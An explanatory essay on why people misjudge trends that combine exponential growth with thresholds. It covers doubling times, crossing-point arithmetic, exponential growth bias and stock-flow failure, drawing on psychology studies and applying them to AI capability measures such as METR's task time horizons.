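# Why people misjudge AI trends that combine steady growth with sudden thresholds

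## Growth, totals and thresholds: the terms needed to read an AI trend

Many measures of artificial intelligence (AI) grow at a fairly steady percentage rate. The consequences people care about tend to appear when a measure reaches a particular level, such as the reliability at which a manager will give a model a job without checking the result, or the price at which the model becomes cheaper than a person. A measure can therefore grow steadily for years with little effect on ordinary life, and then much can change within months even though the growth rate stays the same.

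People misread trends that combine steady growth with sudden thresholds in fairly predictable ways. Psychologists have studied some of these mistakes since at least the 1970s, before anyone applied the findings to AI. A few terms are enough to tell the mistakes apart, and the same terms apply to money and pond plants as well as to computer chips.

### Growth, stocks and flows

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount each period, and exponentially if it increases by the same percentage. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), illustrates the difference with a miser. If he hides $10 a year under his mattress, his hoard grows linearly. If he puts $100 in a bank at 7% interest, he earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and just over $8 in the third, because he also earns interest on the earlier interest.

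Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". In 1650 world population was growing exponentially at about 0.3% a year, and at that rate it needed nearly 250 years to double.

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A colony of yeast whose cells all divide every ten minutes has a doubling time of ten minutes, whether it has two cells or two billion. For slow growth, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so money growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

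The shortcut fails at the growth rates common in AI. For something that triples every year (growth of 200%), it gives a doubling time of about four months, but the correct answer is about seven and a half. The exact doubling time in years is 1 divided by log₂ of the yearly growth factor. Log₂, the base-2 logarithm, is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to a given number. For example, log₂(8) is 3, because 1 doubles to 2, 4 and 8.

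A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment. A flow is the rate at which something adds to the stock or reduces it. The money under the miser's mattress tonight is a stock, and the $10 a year he adds is a flow. You can usually tell them apart by their units, since a stock is measured in dollars and a flow in dollars per year. In AI, the chips installed in the world's data centres are a stock, the chips that companies install each year are a flow into it, and the chips they retire each year are a flow out.

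A stock can keep rising while its inflow falls. If the miser cuts his saving from $10 a year to $5, he still has more money every year. In the bank account, however, the interest is a fixed share of the balance, so stock and flow grow at the same percentage rate and their curves have the same shape. People who have mostly seen cases like the bank account may expect a stock and its inflow to always move together.

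### The pond

A threshold is a level at which a gradually changing quantity starts to have a different effect. For example, a heated room warms gradually until it reaches the temperature set on the thermostat, and then the heating switches off. A crossing point is the date at which a trend reaches a threshold or meets another trend. If the miser's $100 earns 7% a year and he wants a $200 bicycle, his crossing point is about ten years away. If the price of the bicycle also rises by 3% a year, the crossing point is about eighteen years away.

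A puzzle about a pond combines growth with a threshold. *The Limits to Growth* presented it as a French children's riddle. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) included a later version among three questions put to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. In this version, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half?

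The answer is 47 days. The wrong answer that comes to mind first is 24, which Frederick also found to be the most common error. It would be correct if the plant grew linearly. On a one-hectare lake, the doubling plant would be about the size of a postage stamp on day 24.

The plant covers 25% of the water on day 46, 12.5% on day 45, about 6% on day 44, and less than 1% on day 41, a week before it covers the whole lake. A visitor on day 41 would see open water with a little green in one corner.

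Suppose the fish begin to suffocate once the plant covers half the surface. They are unharmed for 46 days and in trouble on day 47, although the plant doubled that day just as it had on every earlier day. The change is sudden for the fish because the growing plant has reached a fixed threshold. Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together, so the last one takes the plant from half the lake to the whole of it. An accurate record of the fish's health would show an abrupt change on day 47, while an equally accurate record of the plant's daily growth rate would show nothing unusual.

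Real thresholds are seldom this sharp. According to the book's second chapter, which applies the riddle to farmland, symptoms of a shortage, such as rising food prices, would appear long before the crossing point. The pond is an extreme case, useful because its arithmetic is simple.

### The same growth on two axes

Most charts have an ordinary axis, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the doubling from 10 to 20 is as tall as the doubling from 50 to 100. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, which raises the line by the same distance each time, so it looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

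The table shows where the last ten days of the pond would fall on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall. The logarithmic chart runs from about 0.1% at the bottom to 100% at the top.

| Day | Share of lake covered | Height on ordinary axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.1% | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 42 | 1.6% | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 44 | 6% | 6 mm | 60 mm |
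| 46 | 25% | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 48 | 100% | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the ordinary chart the line stays near zero and then shoots up, and a reader on day 42 could take it for flat. On the logarithmic chart the line climbs 20 millimetres every two days, so the reader can extend it with a ruler to see when it will reach the top. But the final rise, from a quarter of the lake to all of it, looks no bigger than the rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. This makes the size of the change hard to grasp, which suggests why people might struggle with logarithmic axes, a question researchers have studied in experiments.

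### Calculating the crossing point

No ruler is needed if the doubling time is known. The calculation is to count the doublings that remain and multiply by the time each one takes:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

On day 41 the lily covers 1/128 of the lake. The threshold, full coverage, is 128 times the present value. Because log₂(128) is 7 and the lily doubles every day, it will cover the lake in seven days.

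The same calculation works for an AI measure. Suppose AI models can handle tasks that take a person 1 hour, that this length doubles every 6 months, and that a company would find the models useful once they could handle 32-hour tasks. The ratio of the two lengths is 32, or 5 doublings, so the crossing point is 30 months away.

The example resembles a real measure called the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR developed and keeps up to date in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how demanding a task the model can manage, not how long the model works alone.

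*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) reported a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the figure for leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 200 times 50 minutes, or between 7 and 8 doublings, which at seven months each would take until the second half of 2029. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has a central estimate of mid-2029. One reason for choosing a month was that new employees start to be productive after about that long. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about usefulness, and someone else could defend a week or a year.

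The choice of threshold matters less than it seems to, because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the threshold adds one doubling time, however large the threshold is. METR (2026) put the historical error bars on its time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, and an error of that size moves a crossing point by about one doubling time. A tenfold error in the measurements would move the 2029 date by only about two years.

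*The Limits to Growth* gives a similar result for chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of mining, but 95 years if mining grew by 2.6% a year. With that growth, reserves five times as large would have lasted only 154 years.

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage. If the task length in the round-number example doubled every 4 months instead of 6, the wait would fall from 30 months to 20. A forecaster with limited time should usually work on the growth rate before the threshold.

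### Four ways to misread a trend

Imagine that the pond's owner looks at the water on day 41.

She might reason that because the plant has taken 41 days to cover less than 1% of the surface, she has months to spare. This reasoning is an example of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become.

She might start pulling out lily pads, notice that fewer new ones appear each day, and conclude that the plant is retreating. It is still spreading as long as more pads grow each day than she removes. Her mistake is a stock-flow failure, a failure to infer correctly from a stock's flows how the stock changes. It often takes the form of the correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow. People make the same mistake when they hear that companies installed fewer AI chips this year and conclude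 that the total number of AI chips has fallen.

Or she might see that the fish are well and decide that the plant is harmless. This mistake is called threshold neglect, which means judging a trend by its present effects and overlooking the level at which new effects begin. She can make it even if she knows the exact growth rate, because she also needs to know how much of the plant the fish can tolerate.

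All three leave her unprepared. But she could also err in the other direction, by trusting the doubling too far. Ten days after the plant fills the lake, continued doubling would have it covering 1,024 lakes. That error is easy to avoid with a lake, because its edge is visible. For most trends the limit is hard to see, and growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time.

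METR fits an exponential to its time-horizon data rather than an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. It does this partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and partly because, with only the early part of an S-curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to guess at a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

A careful extrapolation can go wrong when the trend bends, as the population projections in *The Limits to Growth* did. In 1970 there were 3.6 billion people, and the population was growing by 2.1% a year. The book projected around 7 billion in 30 years. It also projected that the population would quadruple within 60 years if death rates kept falling and birth rates fell no faster than they had, which would mean about 14 billion people by 2030. Birth rates fell faster, and the population was about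 6.1 billion in 2000 and is a little over 8 billion now.

The book was more cautious about incomes. It warned that its extrapolated figures for the year 2000 would almost certainly not come true, and added that anyone who rejects an extrapolation should specify which factor will change, by how much, and when. It is fair to ask the same of people who say an AI trend must soon flatten and of people who assume it won't.

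Trends can also bend upward. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that several measures clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from early 2025 would have predicted a time horizon of six or seven hours by then. Public models reached up to 27 hours, although on a new and harder set of tasks.

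The technology writer Ramez Naam drew nearly the opposite lesson in the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with figures for work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By the crossing formula, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, if performance on real work grows as fast as on benchmarks. Naam argues that it does not, and that the gap is widening. Both findings can be true, since benchmark tasks and a day's work at OpenAI are different things to measure.

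## Why people underestimate exponential growth

The pond's owner sees nearly clear water on day 41 and thinks she has months to spare. Psychologists have measured this mistake for about fifty years. They show people the beginning of an exponential series, or state its growth rate, and ask for a later value. Most answers are too low, and when growth is fast they are often less than a tenth of the correct figure. Researchers still disagree about why people answer this way and how much harm the error does in ordinary life.

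### The pollution index

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an index of pollution for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Apart from rounding, each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. At that rate, the index would reach about 22,000.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summed up how people had continued such series. People did multiply by a constant factor each year, which is the right method, but their factor was too small. It fitted the formula

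perceived yearly growth factor = α × e^(β × b)

where e is the constant 2.718 and b is the true growth exponent, which is 1 for the pollution index. The number β is the share of the true exponent that a person takes in, and α is a general upward adjustment. Perfect judgement would mean that both equal 1. Wagenaar and Timmers put α at 1 or a little more, and β typically below 0.2.

Someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would multiply the pollution index by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7, and forecast about 400. Raising α to 1.1 brings the forecast to about 650, still far below 22,000.

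Wagenaar's group then looked for ways to improve the forecasts. Tables worked better than graphs. Forecasting one year at a time gave the same β as forecasting all the years at once, and extra data points didn't help either. Showing the inverse of the series did help. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a rising number of people per square kilometre or as a shrinking area of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found a considerably smaller error with decreasing series. About a quarter of the people who worked from numbers also gave the mathematically correct continuation, so the error is common but not universal.

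In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers published three experiments that used duckweed spreading over a pond, to test whether people underestimated growth only when it was presented in numbers and charts. People underestimated the duckweed's growth too. Much like the 1978 paper, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result as people extrapolating exponentially but with too small an exponent.

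These early studies call for some caution. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) reviewed a seminal, increasingly cited study of exponential extrapolation and judged it seriously flawed. Hamann sees the case as a reminder that even experienced, well-meaning researchers readily underestimate exponential dynamics, and that later researchers can repeat an error for decades. The warning applies most directly to the 1975 experiment, because so much later work built on it.

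Apart from Hamann's case, the pollution series has a weakness because rounding barely changes the early figures, but five years of compounding magnifies the difference. Taking the growth factor from the last two figures (148 ÷ 55) gives a forecast of about 20,900, while taking it from the first two (7 ÷ 3) gives about 10,200. The size of the measured error therefore depends on which "correct" answer the researcher picks, but 400 and 650 are much too low by any of these standards. Later experiments mostly avoid the problem by telling people the growth rate.

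### A straight line, or compounding that is too slow

Economists wanted a formula for the error to use in models of saving and debt. A person who underestimates compound interest will think a loan is cheaper, and a savings plan less worthwhile, than it is. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) sets out the main candidate formulas, in which V is the starting value, r is the growth rate and t is the time.

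Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman kept only the β from the earlier formula:

perceived value = V × (1 + r)^(β × t)

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff instead mixed the true curve with a straight line:

perceived value = α × V × (1 + r)^t + (1 − α) × V × (1 + r × t)

Their α has a different meaning from Wagenaar's. At 1 the person sees the growth correctly, and at 0 she sees a straight line.

The miser's $100, left in the bank at 7% for 30 years, grows to $761. A straight-line thinker adds $7 a year and expects $310. Levy and Tasoff's formula, with an α of 0.5, gives a forecast of $536, halfway between the two. Stango and Zinman's formula, with a β of 0.5, gives $276, which is lower than the straight-line forecast because this person compounds as if the interest rate were 3.4%.

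The two kinds of forecaster also discover their mistakes at different times. The one who compounds too slowly is wrong from the first year, when she expects about $103 and has $107. The one who extrapolates in a straight line is exactly right in the first year and nearly right in the second, so the early results give her no reason to doubt her method, and the growth is well under way by the time the gap is obvious.

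Researchers have not settled whether slow compounding or a polynomial better describes people's forecasts. The 1970s experiments support slow compounding, because people who forecast year by year kept applying the same multiplier. But Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, re-examined Gideon Keren's data on inflation forecasts and argued that a polynomial fitted them better. A polynomial uses fixed powers of time, such as its square, so the curve bends upward while its percentage growth shrinks each year. Schonger and Sele treat the formulas they discuss as "as-if" models, which try to predict people's answers without claiming to describe how people arrive at them.

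### One epidemic, described in two ways

Schonger and Sele's experiment suggests that a person's fitted β depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question, rather than being a fixed trait like height.

In late March 2020, during Switzerland's first wave of COVID-19, researchers questioned 227 people about an imaginary country in which 974 people had caught a disease. Nearly all were university students, and none studied mathematics, science or engineering. One randomly chosen group read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the other read that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Both groups had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be in 30 days.

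The students also answered a version with slower growth of 9% a day, which doubles cases every eight days. In a third question, they estimated how many cases the country would avoid by reducing the faster growth rate to the slower one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the daily percentage | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slower growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
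| Cases after 30 days, faster growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth was faster, 90% of the students given the growth rate as a percentage answered too low, compared with 67% of those given the doubling time. When growth was slower, the shares were 65% and 41%.

These errors are easier to see in doublings. Growing from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings. The median answer from the percentage group covers about four of them, and the median from the doubling-time group covers about eight. In the imaginary country, the disease would pass 15,000 cases on day 12 and reach about 250,000 on day 24. So the typical student in the percentage group gave an estimate for day 30 that the disease would reach around day 12. A hospital that planned its beds around that estimate would face that many cases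 about 18 days earlier than expected.

Neither formula fits these answers with a single parameter value. In Stango and Zinman's version, the median answer to the fast-growth question implies a β of 0.39 for the percentage group and 0.80 for the doubling-time group, even though the groups were randomly assigned and judged the same epidemic. β also varies within the percentage group, whose median answer to the slow-growth question implies 0.63. With a β of 0.39, that answer would have been about 2,700 instead of 5,000. Levy and Tasoff's α changes too, from 0.006 for fast growth to 0.15 for slow growth.

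These formulas may partly measure how hard the arithmetic is. Few people can multiply 1.26 by itself 30 times in their heads, but ten doublings, which give about the same result, are manageable because they multiply a number by about a thousand. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, also asked some students when cases would reach a given number instead of how many there would be.

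Students had the most trouble judging the benefit of slowing the growth. Most underestimated it by more than their own forecasts implied. Schonger and Sele estimated that, among students who answered this question first, the percentage group credited the measures with only 37% of the gap between their own fast and slow forecasts, and the doubling-time group credited them with 14%. Describing growth in doubling times improved the simple forecasts but did little to help students judge the benefit of slowing it.

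People who disagree about AI are often arguing over which of two exponential rates is right. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, it grows about 100-fold over the same period, even though the difference between the two doubling times sounds modest.

### Estimates of a real epidemic

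COVID-19 let researchers test people on growth that was happening around them. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, figures that had been widely reported in the news. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, partly by guessing higher numbers for the early days.

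People can underestimate how fast a problem has grown without underestimating its current size. If they remember the early numbers as larger than they were, the latest number will alarm them less because the increase seems smaller.

In April 2020, Hutzler and colleagues showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The daily growth rate averaged between 31% and 38% and fell gradually, as it had in real outbreaks. Volunteers underestimated most when the graph had a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, as it would if the same chart had to include a country further into its epidemic. With a logarithmic axis, their forecasts were close to correct at the slowest growth rate but still too low at the faster ones.

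*Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports a worldwide online experiment in which people saw several weeks of real case data and predicted the number of cases some weeks later. Their predictions curved upward much less than the real case counts. Respondents from countries at a later stage of the epidemic had a larger bias, even though they had already seen an outbreak take off. Showing the earlier data as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias, which agrees with what Wagenaar's group had found about tables in the 1970s.

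### Education, money, calculators and warnings

There is only weak evidence that education corrects the error, as it should if ignorance were the cause. Schonger and Sele's participants were largely future lawyers, doctors and architects, and most got the answers badly wrong. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours*, found that mathematical education made no difference to the bias until people had received a short lesson on the subject. People with more mathematical education gained more from the lesson.

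Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it either. After Schonger and Sele's students answered, the researchers asked them how most other participants had probably done. In the percentage group, 83% thought the others had answered too low, and in the doubling-time group 91% did. The question was about other people and came at the end, so the students may not have had the bias in mind while they were answering, which weakens the finding slightly. Still, they had spent weeks reading news stories about exponential growth.

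Lammers and colleagues had more success when they warned some participants before asking for estimates. The three-sentence warning explained that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were actually doubling every three days. Participants who read it gave estimates that curved upward more than those of participants who read nothing, but their estimates were still too low.

In another study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some first estimated the number on four intermediate dates, each three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made a single estimate. This seems to contradict the 1970s finding that forecasting in steps makes no difference. The most likely explanation is that the earlier participants had to work out the growth factor from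 the data, got it wrong, and repeated the error at each step. When people know the doubling time and the steps match it, they only have to double a number at each step.

Financial incentives and calculators don't fully correct misjudgments of exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) paid people according to their performance and separated arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. A calculator can fix the arithmetic, but a person who doesn't understand that growth compounds will use it to calculate the wrong thing. Participants strongly overestimated their accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much the help would have improved their answers.

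People can't be relied on to correct their own underestimates of exponential growth, even though every phone has a free calculator. They have to suspect an estimate before they will check it, and the people who most need to check don't reliably know that they do.

### Does a better estimate change what people do?

Lammers and colleagues found that participants who read the three-sentence warning, or who estimated in steps, were more in favour of social distancing than the comparison groups. In the study with steps, the higher estimates statistically accounted for the increase in support. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is reasonable evidence that the warning and the stepwise estimates caused the increase. Both differences were statistically significant, but by a modest margin, and the studies measured opinions given in an online survey, which people don't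 have to act on.

Banerjee and colleagues found that people who underestimated exponential growth reported complying markedly less with the World Health Organization's safety recommendations and being less alarmed when others violated them. They also reported more faith in their government's actions. The study did not assign this bias at random, so something else, such as general trust or indifference, could explain both the forecasts and the reported behaviour.

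The main evidence on the other side comes from a 2020 paper by Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues. *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* reports a survey of 6,880 people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States. Respondents were asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if one person infected two others on the first day and each infected person then infected two more a day. The share who chose "three weeks", which the researchers scored as correct, ranged from 13% in the United States to 22% in Italy. Respondents who chose that answer were generally no more willing than others to avoid crowds, wear a mask or keep their children home from school. How much they worried about the virus predicted their willingness much better.

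The scoring is open to question. Three weeks is right if each person infects two others once and then stops. If everyone keeps infecting two people every day, as the wording suggests, the total triples daily and the whole city is ill in 13 days, so "two weeks" is the better answer. Counting both as correct raises the share of correct answers to between 21% and 31%. Between 69% and 80% of respondents in each country still chose four weeks or longer, so most people did underestimate the growth. But when the researchers compared people who understood with people who didn't, they put some of those who gave the best answers in the wrong group.

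The survey also had little room to find an effect, because average willingness to wear a mask was already above 90% in Chile and China. A question about an imaginary flu tests a general skill, while Lammers and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the epidemic they were living through. A person might have the skill and never apply it to the news. Together, the studies suggest that correcting a specific forecast can shift opinion somewhat, but that general numeracy does little by itself.

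This evidence is thin. For their systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) searched five databases and had found only about a dozen suitable studies by February 2022. The studies differed too much in method and in what they measured for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

### Expecting growth to slow

Some answers that the experiments count as errors may be sensible expectations. Growth eventually slows, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a pond plant runs out of water to cover. Someone who sees 20 days of rising cases and gives a low figure for day 30 might expect people to start staying at home. Hutzler and colleagues assumed that such measures would have little effect within ten days, but their volunteers may not have. Forecasting researchers use the term "trend dampening" for the habit of expecting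 smaller rises and gentler falls than the data imply.

Dampening can't fully explain why people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. If people underestimated every rising trend, they would have done so there. Schonger and Sele's students also didn't have to guess whether the growth would continue, because they were told in the question that it did.

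Progress in ability may be a special case, because people have strong expectations about learning. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) found that people expect skill learning to slow down over time. Piano students, for example, improve noticeably every week at first but hardly at all once they are advanced. Someone who thinks of an AI model as a kind of learner could therefore forecast a slowdown without misunderstanding compounding.

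Exponential growth bias and the expectation that learning will slow both lead to forecasts that are too low, but they call for different remedies. A person with exponential growth bias should raise her forecast once she learns the doubling time and counts the doublings. A person who expects learning to slow will accept that arithmetic but reject the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate. To change her mind, she would need evidence about the trend itself, such as the fact that the doubling time of METR's time horizons has recently fallen, when she would have expected it to lengthen.

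## Why people confuse a total with its rate of change, and what this does to readings of AI

News about a trend often gives its rate of change. A chip maker announces its sales for the quarter, or a reviewer describes how much better a new AI model is than the last one. To work out how many chips exist, or how good the models now are, a reader has to add that change to what was already there. Many people do this badly, including people who have studied calculus.

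### The bathtub and the department store

A total behaves like the water level in a bathtub. The level rises when water runs in faster than it drains, falls when water drains faster than it runs in, and otherwise stays the same. It can therefore keep rising after someone turns the tap down, just as the miser's hoard kept growing after he halved his saving.

In 2000 Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed. The flow patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students drew the right answer. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, looked for the reason, mostly with a task that needs no drawing.

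In the task, participants see a graph with two lines, one for the number of people entering a department store each minute and one for the number leaving, over half an hour. They answer four questions: when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the most people were in the store, and when the fewest were.

The first two questions only require reading the graph, but the other two require the bathtub rule. More people enter than leave until the lines cross at minute 13, and after that more leave than enter, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It must be emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so the store loses twice as many people as it had gained and is emptiest at the end, minute 30.

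Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 students in a graduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% answered each of the first two questions correctly. Only 44% knew when the store was fullest, and 31% knew when it was emptiest, although the researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one.

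Asked when the store was fullest, 29% wrongly chose minute 8, when it was gaining people fastest. Asked when it was emptiest, 30% wrongly chose minute 17, when it was losing people fastest. Others (17% and 25%, respectively) wrongly said that nobody could tell from the graph.

The mistake is easier to see in a shorter version that the researchers made for a later experiment. The last two columns of this table, which the students did not get, show how to calculate the answer.

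| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change in that minute | People compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

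The store gains the most people in minute 2, but it is fullest in minutes 6 and 7, when it has stopped gaining people. It loses the most people in minute 9 and is emptiest in minute 12.

### Explanations that did not hold up

Cronin and colleagues tested whether the students had struggled because they had too many numbers to handle or disliked graphs. They gave the twelve-minute version to 271 students on the same course in a later term, as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. With the line graph, 52% and 41% answered the two hard questions correctly, not reliably better than the first group's 44% and 31%. Students given the table or text did no better than those given graphs. The bar graph produced the best scores, 69% and 55%, but its lead over the line graph could have been due to chance.

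Familiarity made no clear difference either. The researchers gave 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University the same curves with one of three stories, about people in a store, water in a bathtub, or the distance between two moving cars. Overall, 28% and 26% got the two hard questions right, respectively, and the bathtub group did about as badly as the others. This is the weakest of the experiments because each group had 13 to 18 people, too few to detect a moderate benefit.

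To test the effect of effort, researchers let students at George Mason University go home as soon as all four of their answers were right, and otherwise kept them for an hour. On the first try the students did no better than those with no such incentive, with 16% and 13% getting the hard questions right. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. Those who eventually got both hard questions right needed 4.6 attempts on average, and nearly one in five never found the fullest minute. Many didn't believe it when told their answers were wrong.

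In the next experiment's warm-up, 37 students had to say how many people were in an initially empty store after each of the first five minutes if 10 entered and 5 left every minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, but 18 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, correctly working out the change but reporting it as the total. None of these 18 could tell from the graph that followed when the store was fullest, while about half of the other students could. Difficulty with graphs or arithmetic can't explain the warm-up mistake. About half of the students seem not to have understood, or not to have thought of, adding each minute's change to the previous total.

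### Copying the shape of the flow

Instead of adding up, people often use the correlation heuristic, which means assuming that a total follows the same pattern as its inflow or net change. In the last experiment, 282 MIT students each saw one of eight graphs of people entering and leaving a store, and drew a graph of the number inside underneath. Only 54% drew a curve of the right general shape. Of the rest, 71% drew a line with the same shape as the number entering or the net change.

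Two of the eight graphs resemble situations that come up with AI. In one, the number of people entering a store climbs steadily while the number leaving stays constant. The store gains more people each minute than the minute before, so the total climbs faster and faster. More than half of the students got this wrong, nearly all by drawing a straight line. Someone who makes this error will underestimate the later total, as people with exponential growth bias do, but for a different reason.

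In the other graph, the number entering falls but never drops below the number leaving, so the store keeps filling, more and more slowly. On this graph, 44% of students drew the total incorrectly. A third of them, or about 15% of everyone who saw the graph, drew a falling total. More drew a straight rising line because they saw that the store was still gaining people but missed that the gains were shrinking. So reading a falling inflow as a falling total was fairly rare among MIT students looking at a simple graph. People who only read a headline may make this mistake more often, since they don't see the outflow.

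The correlation heuristic gives the right answer when the net flow grows exponentially, as in the miser's bank account, which helps to explain why people rely on it. In symbols:

net flow = e^(g × t)

stock = e^(g × t) ÷ g

Here g is the growth rate and t is time, and the two formulas differ only by a constant. Cronin and colleagues call the match an accident, because it breaks with any departure from pure exponential growth.

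A total and its rate of change can happen to rise together for a long time. Between 1950 and 2005, the yearly US budget deficit, which is a flow, and the national debt, which is a stock, both grew greatly, with a correlation of 0.80 (a perfect match would be 1). Someone who confused the two would seldom have noticed the mistake. But a smaller deficit still adds to the debt, which can shrink only if the government runs a surplus.

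### Objections to the store task

Some researchers think the store task makes people look worse than they are, because it asks about single minutes and the peaks in the graph draw attention. When Korzilius and colleagues had people think aloud as they solved it, most concentrated on the peaks and the difference between them. Fischer and Gonzalez found fewer errors among people first prompted to attend to overall patterns instead of details. Fewer people also made errors when the questions asked about the general trend instead of one point in time.

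Overlooking the big picture is not the whole problem, because people who can see it still make mistakes. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested this on 957 people recruited online. The participants judged which of the two areas between the lines was larger in 18 versions of the graph, and they were right about 98% of the time. They then answered the usual questions about one version. Only 18% knew when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest, and those who had judged the areas best did no better than the rest.

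The correlation heuristic does not account for every wrong answer in the same experiment. Of those who were wrong about the fullest moment, about half chose a peak in the inflow or net inflow, and a third said that it was impossible to tell. Some of this second group may have thought that they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start, which is a more careful mistake than assuming that the total follows the same pattern as the flow.

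Presenting the problem in other ways has helped only a little. *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control* (Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues) reviews the attempts, including 2015 work by Fischer, Degen and Funke, and describes their success as limited. People make the error even when they pour real water through a funnel into a beaker to reach a target level. Practice on simulators has worked better. In one study, people who tried to stabilise carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere made fewer mistakes than people who only read a description of the problem.

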